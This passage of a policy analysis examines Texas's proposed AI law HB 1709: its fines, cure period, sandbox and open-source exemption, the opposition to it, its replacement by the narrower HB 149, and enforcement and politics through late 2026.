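| Banned use not cured in time, or any incurable violation | $40,000 to $100,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Continuing to operate in violation, per day | $1,000 to $20,000 | $2,000 to $40,000 |

The bill did not define an "uncurable" violation or specify who would decide which violations were uncurable. It also did not define a single violation, so a lender whose biased score affected 1,000 borrowers might have committed one violation or 1,000. The attorney general could "assess and collect" the fines, and the bill did not clearly require a court to approve them first.

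The fines for banned uses had another gap, because they applied only to a "developer or deployer". The bill defined a deployer as someone who deploys a high-risk system, and a developer as someone who builds a high-risk system or modifies an AI system. But its definition of a high-risk system excluded any system that broke one of the bans. Under a literal reading, a company that built a banned system from scratch and had no other AI products was neither a developer nor a deployer, so the attorney general could seek a court order to stop it but could not fine it. A court might have rejected that reading because the result was so odd.

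### Ball's estimate for seven hiring tools

Ball estimated that the employer in his example, with seven AI hiring tools, could be fined $350,000 to $1.4 million if it wrote no impact assessments or did not follow its own policies. The lower figure is seven times the $50,000 minimum fine. The upper figure is harder to account for, because fines for seven missing assessments would total at most $700,000.

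| Case | Violations | Total fines |
|---|---|---|
| One missing assessment for each of seven tools | 7 | $350,000 to $700,000 |
| Two ordinary violations for each of seven tools | 14 | $700,000 to $1.4 million |
| One missing assessment for each of four high-risk tools | 4 | $200,000 to $400,000 |
| One missing assessment for each of two high-risk tools | 2 | $100,000 to $200,000 |
| All missing assessments written within the 30 days | 0 uncured | $0 |

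Ball's upper figure requires either two violations per tool or the $200,000 maximum for banned uses and violations that cannot be cured. Only two of his seven tools were fairly clearly high-risk, and two more may have been, so the lower rows are more realistic.

He also left out the cure period. In his example, an employer had not written the assessments because it did not know about the law. The employer would have learned of the problem from the attorney general's notice and could have written the missing documents within 30 days, though doing this well for several systems might have been difficult. The violation would have been harder to cure if a tool had already discriminated against applicants.

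An employer that refused to comply could have paid more than Ball estimated. At the maximum daily rate of $40,000, the fines for continuing to operate in violation would have reached $1.4 million in 35 days.

### The lost right to sue

Under the October draft, consumers could sue a developer or deployer whose violation of one of the bans affected them. They could not win damages, but they could recover their legal fees and ask a court to declare the practice unlawful and order the company to stop. If the company disobeyed, the court had to impose daily penalties. Consumers could sue even if another court had blocked the attorney general from enforcing the law, unless that ruling was binding on the court hearing their case.

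Capriglione removed all of this from HB 1709, so enforcement would have depended on the attorney general's priorities and budget. A consumer could complain but could not force the office to act. The president of EFF-Austin, a consumer advocacy group, later made the same criticism of HB 149 in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), arguing that such laws need citizens' lawsuits to have "teeth".

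### The testing sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products for a limited time under relaxed rules. HB 1709 would have created one for AI, run by the state's Department of Information Resources together with the Council. The bill required applicants to describe their system, assess its risks and explain how they would deal with any harm. They could then test it for up to 36 months, or longer if the department found good cause, but the bans still applied. They also had to report every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and feedback from consumers.

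Even opponents of the bill liked the idea. Ball called it "quite positive" in his essay on the October draft, and R Street thought it a sensible step that Texas could build on. Roberts replied that it offered only temporary relief, because companies would face the full rules as soon as they left.

The bill was also unclear about what relief the sandbox offered. It described the sandbox as covering both testing and deployment, but exempted participants from its own AI rules only for work before deployment. Companies outside the sandbox already had some protection before deployment, since the attorney general could not seek civil penalties for undeployed systems kept away from customers. The sandbox might have been more useful for relief from other state regulations, such as those on health care or finance, but the bill did not list which ones the department could waive.

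### The open-source exemption

HB 1709 exempted developers of open-source AI systems from its AI rules, including the bans, on three conditions:

- nobody deployed the system as a high-risk system
- the developer had taken "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody could use it as one without substantially modifying it
- the developer had published its weights, meaning the numbers a model learns in training, and its technical architecture

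Ball thought the exemption bordered on nonsensical, because the developer of an open language model cannot control what people do with it. R Street had made a similar objection to the October draft. The bill required only reasonable steps, not a guarantee, but it is hard to think of a step that would work for a language model. An employer can use one to rank job applicants just by typing an instruction, without modifying the model.

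The bill defined an open-source system as one that people can use "for any purpose" without the owner's permission. A developer that tried to qualify for the open-source exemption in the obvious way, by forbidding high-risk uses in its licence, could therefore have lost the exemption.

The definition, which was new in December, also required enough information about the training data for an expert to build a substantially equivalent system. Many companies publish a model's weights without that much detail, so those models would not have qualified. Ball complained that the bill defined open-source AI in two different ways, but the provisions can be read together as a definition followed by extra conditions.

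The exemption would have worked better for specialised systems of little use in decisions about jobs or loans. An open-source image generator might well have met all the conditions, which would also have exempted its developer from the ban on systems "capable of" producing sexual deepfakes.

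## The opposition, the replacement bill and what followed, 2024 to 2026

Free-market policy groups led the public opposition to HB 1709, starting before Capriglione filed it. More than 20 organisations sent Texas lawmakers a joint letter about the October draft. They called the draft "well-intentioned" but warned that its "burdensome compliance costs" could stifle the state's AI industry and that it would make Texas unwelcoming to open-source projects. Americans for Tax Reform, whose president, Grover Norquist, signed the letter, published excerpts from it. Norquist wanted Texas to copy Utah's "light-touch AI framework" instead.

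Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* made the fullest argument about investment. The libertarian think tank predicted that some companies would give up on AI or move to other states, and that Texas could lose projects such as Stargate, a planned $500 billion network of data centres. But the bill covered anyone whose products Texans used, wherever the computers were, so a company that moved away and still sold to Texans would still have had to comply.

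The foundation also objected to allowing private lawsuits and to restricting emotion recognition, but both provisions were only in the October draft, and Capriglione had already removed them. Its concern for mid-sized companies was better founded, because a growing company would have taken on all the bill's duties at once when it passed the federal size limit for small businesses.

Industry groups such as the Software & Information Industry Association and the Insurance Council of Texas made narrower objections to particular provisions. TCJL called HB 1709 "still a work in progress".

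### Did existing law already cover the problem?

Many opponents argued that the bill duplicated existing law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote in October 2024 that discrimination was "already flatly illegal under Texas and federal statutes", according to a news report excerpted in the institute's *Consumer group finds flaws in ‘woke’ Texas AI bill*. Hodan Omaar made a similar argument to Meyer, saying the bill would "effectively add a third layer of regulation". Omaar worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft.

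They were right that HB 1709 did not make any new kind of discrimination illegal. Its main addition was a requirement that companies look for problems and record what they found before anyone complained. Ball acknowledged that this was what was new about such bills, but he did not think it was worth the cost.

One of Ball's examples seems to support the case for prevention more than he acknowledged. Hospitals used software trained on past spending to recommend care, and it recommended less care for Black patients because less had been spent on them. Ball called this poor design and argued that companies find many such faults in testing and that existing law can deal with the rest. But patients cannot see what the software recommends for other people, and a hospital may not check unless it has to. HB 1709 might not have exposed the fault either, because its impact assessment covered only known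 or reasonably foreseeable risks and did not require a statistical test.

Omaar also warned that "a patchwork of state mandates" would hold back a national approach. Capriglione had used the same argument to support a state bill. Both had a point. HB 1709 would have overridden city and county rules on high-risk systems, but it defined "high-risk" differently from Colorado, so a company operating in both states would have had to apply two tests.

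### Disparate impact

Ball made a deeper objection in Hyperdimensional. He argued that bills like HB 1709 only make sense if companies can be at fault for discrimination they did not intend. If the law punished only deliberate discrimination, there would be little point in making companies state in writing that they were not doing it. The bills therefore relied on disparate impact, which he called one of the most culturally contentious issues of the past decade. He could hardly imagine a bill that conflicted more with the Republican Party's priorities.

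Ball was largely right about how the bill worked. Few companies set out to build a biased lending model, so an impact assessment is mainly useful for finding effects that nobody intended. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill was redundant. If courts already accept disparate-impact claims, as Ball wrote, he was partly objecting to existing discrimination law. The bill would have extended that law's reach, though, by imposing a duty of care on developers and distributors as well as on the employer or lender that made the decision.

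### The 5 to 17% estimate

Ball also tried to estimate the cost. He cited an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that the EU AI Act could typically add 5 to 15% to a company's spending on AI, and up to 17%. He thought these figures could be a rough guide to the cost of the American bills.

The think tank's estimates are a poor guide to HB 1709 because they were made for a different law, before ChatGPT appeared. Ball thought the cost could be higher now that companies use general-purpose models for so many tasks. Other factors suggest a lower cost in Texas. Both measures put most of their duties on high-risk systems, so a percentage of all AI spending would exaggerate the burden on a company that mostly used AI for other things. HB 1709 also exempted small businesses and let companies use one assessment for several similar systems.

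### The bill's defenders

Capriglione defended HB 1709 in general terms. In a press release quoted in Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence*, he said that Texas should approach AI "with necessary care" and protect public trust, privacy and safety while remaining a technology hub. He also promised protection from censorship by AI content moderation. In February 2025 he answered his critics in a message to Pluribus News, calling algorithmic bias and censorship "valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability". The mention of censorship gave conservatives a reason of their own to support the bill, but he did not address the objections about cost and duplication in either statement.

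The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, was sympathetic to the bill. In *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), it called the duty of reasonable care one of the bill's "substantial protections". It thought a Republican bill acceptable to Democrats might influence other states and Congress.

Other defenders wanted a stronger bill. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Meyer that HB 1709 was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the EU AI Act, and he wanted Capriglione to close the loophole for human rubber-stamping. The Consumer Federation of America testified to the working group about the Texas and Connecticut bills and a model for other states. It warned against overly broad exemptions and legal defences, and asked for a private right of action and enough money for enforcement, according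 to its *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*.

### Capriglione's replacement bill

Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025, the last day for new bills. The House referred HB 1709 to a committee the same day, nearly three months after he had filed it, according to BillTrack50's *TX HB1709*. Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two Step* pointed out that this was Capriglione's own committee, on the Delivery of Government Efficiency. HB 1709 never left the committee, and since he chaired it, he had evidently given up on the bill himself.

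The new bill had no duties for high-risk systems, but it banned "political viewpoint discrimination". Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, as filed, prohibited online services from using AI to block, demonetise or demote users because of their political speech. Thierer praised the rewrite as a "sensible course correction" but had doubts about the ban, according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directed a technology policy centre at New York University, told the outlet that the US Supreme Court had more or less rejected such provisions and that the new bill was "far more minimalist" than the old one.

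Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, still opposed the bill. In testimony on 26 March, Czerniawski (2025) thanked Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" but argued that the political-speech rules would violate the First Amendment rights of social media companies. The final act did not include those rules or the right to appeal an AI system's decision, which Capriglione had kept in the March version.

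The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April, and the Senate passed an amended version unanimously a month later. The House accepted the amendments on 30 May by 121 votes to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on 22 June. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) called it a "significant departure" from the 2024 bill.

### Why did he change course?

Spencer Ward, the executive director of the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, told Pluribus News that the new bill was "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" of the previous few months. Capriglione did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

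The text of the replacement bill is consistent with Ward's account. Capriglione removed the impact assessments, specified that disparate impact alone was not sufficient proof, and took away the Council's power to make binding rules. Opponents had criticised HB 1709 on all three points, but the changes do not show whether they persuaded him or he simply thought that the bill could not pass.

Other accounts emphasize national politics more. The Transparency Coalition blamed lobbying by technology companies, emboldened by President Trump's return to office, and wrote that Capriglione's fellow Republicans "felt the weather change" in February. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, also blamed industry pressure and the Trump administration's approach to AI. Neither named a lobbyist or legislator who changed Capriglione's mind. Trump's election victory cannot be the whole explanation,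 because Capriglione filed HB 1709 seven weeks after it, but the administration's later actions may have made the bill harder to pass.

### How the two bills compare

The table compares Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709*, as filed, with Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as enacted.

| | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Reasonable care, reports, risk policies and notices | No special duties |
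| Impact assessments | Every year, and after substantial changes | None |
| Discrimination | Duty to guard against it, with no mention of intent | Ban on intentional discrimination; disparate impact is not enough by itself |
| Other bans | Some depended on a system's effects or capabilities | Mostly depend on intent; social scoring ban covers only government |
| Notice to consumers | From companies whose high-risk systems interact with them | From government agencies and health care providers |
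| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| The Council | Could make some rules | Cannot make binding rules |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fines for ordinary violations | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Highest fines | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day | The same |

The change to an intent standard matters most. The hospital software in Ball's example would not violate HB 149 unless someone had meant it to discriminate, however large the effect on Black patients. The attorney general can use statistics to support a case but also needs other evidence of intent. The Transparency Coalition warned that intent to cause harm would be "very hard to prove".

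Driscoll saw a possible conflict with another clause, which tells courts to interpret the act broadly to protect people. Courts usually give a specific clause priority over a general one, so the limit on disparate impact would probably prevail.

Insurers got much of what they had asked for. The act leaves insurance regulation to the Department of Insurance and exempts insurers from the discrimination ban if insurance law already covers them. It also treats federally insured banks as complying with the ban if they follow banking law.

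HB 149 also fixed some of HB 1709's drafting mistakes. The definitions of developer and deployer no longer depend on a system being high-risk, so a company that builds only banned systems can now be fined. Courts decide which violations cannot be cured. But the act still presumes that companies used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires it.

### Virginia and Colorado

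Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill on 20 February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* noted that he vetoed it even though observers considered it friendlier to business than Colorado's act. Capriglione had filed HB 149 ten days before the veto, so the veto cannot have prompted him to replace HB 1709.

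Youngkin's reasons resembled those of the Texas opponents. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), he objected to a "rigid framework" that would most burden small firms and startups, and he argued that existing laws already protected consumers. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million, which apparently left out the companies that would have used the systems and written the impact assessments.

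In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act, the model for HB 1709, with the narrower Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state had never applied the 2024 act, so nobody knows what its duties would have cost or how much discrimination they would have prevented.

### HB 149 in force

HB 149 took effect on 1 January 2026. By early June, the attorney general had not sued anyone under it or imposed any penalties, according to Driscoll. The Council had issued no guidance, and no sandbox participants had been announced.

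The act's timetable may explain part of the delay. The attorney general can demand information under the act only after receiving a complaint through a dedicated online form, which the office had until 1 September 2026 to publish. HB 1709 would have required only reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

Meanwhile, Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, used older laws. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) called him "an aggressive enforcer" of consumer protection and privacy laws against AI companies. In September 2024 his office settled with Pieces Technologies, a health care AI company, over its accuracy claims. According to Driscoll, the company agreed to explain its accuracy figures and to tell customers about its training data and its products' known limitations. HB 1709 would have required similar documents from developers of high-risk systems before any dispute arose.

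In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws. The state alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT's safety deceptively and failed to protect young users, according to Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported that the complaint called the chatbot addictive to children and prone to giving harmful advice. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) had reported in July that other states were taking the same approach.

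These cases partly support the opponents' claim that existing law applies to AI. The Texas cases were about deception and children's safety, whereas HB 1709 was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Victims often cannot see that kind of discrimination, and the cases do not show that enforcing existing law uncovers it.

HB 149's narrowness may also protect it from federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that require bias testing. Driscoll thought HB 149 was a poor target because it bans conduct rather than prescribing procedures. HB 1709 would probably have been more exposed because it called for discrimination assessments.

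### The 2026 election and the next session

Democrats won every statewide race in Texas in November 2026 (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott to become the first Democrat elected governor since 1990 (Scripps News, 2026, *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset*). Nathan Johnson won the attorney general's office, which enforces HB 149 (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*). Hinojosa and Johnson had both promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

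Johnson could enforce HB 149 more actively, but he would need a new law to act against unintentional discrimination. Democrats will control the House when the legislature meets in January 2027, but Republicans kept the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*). Reviving HB 1709 would therefore need Republican votes.

Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the first day of filing, according to *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026). One of the AI proposals, House Bill 914, would make businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. HB 149 places that duty mainly on government agencies. No bill to restore HB 1709's high-risk duties appears to have attracted public attention by early December, though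 legislators still had several months to file one.
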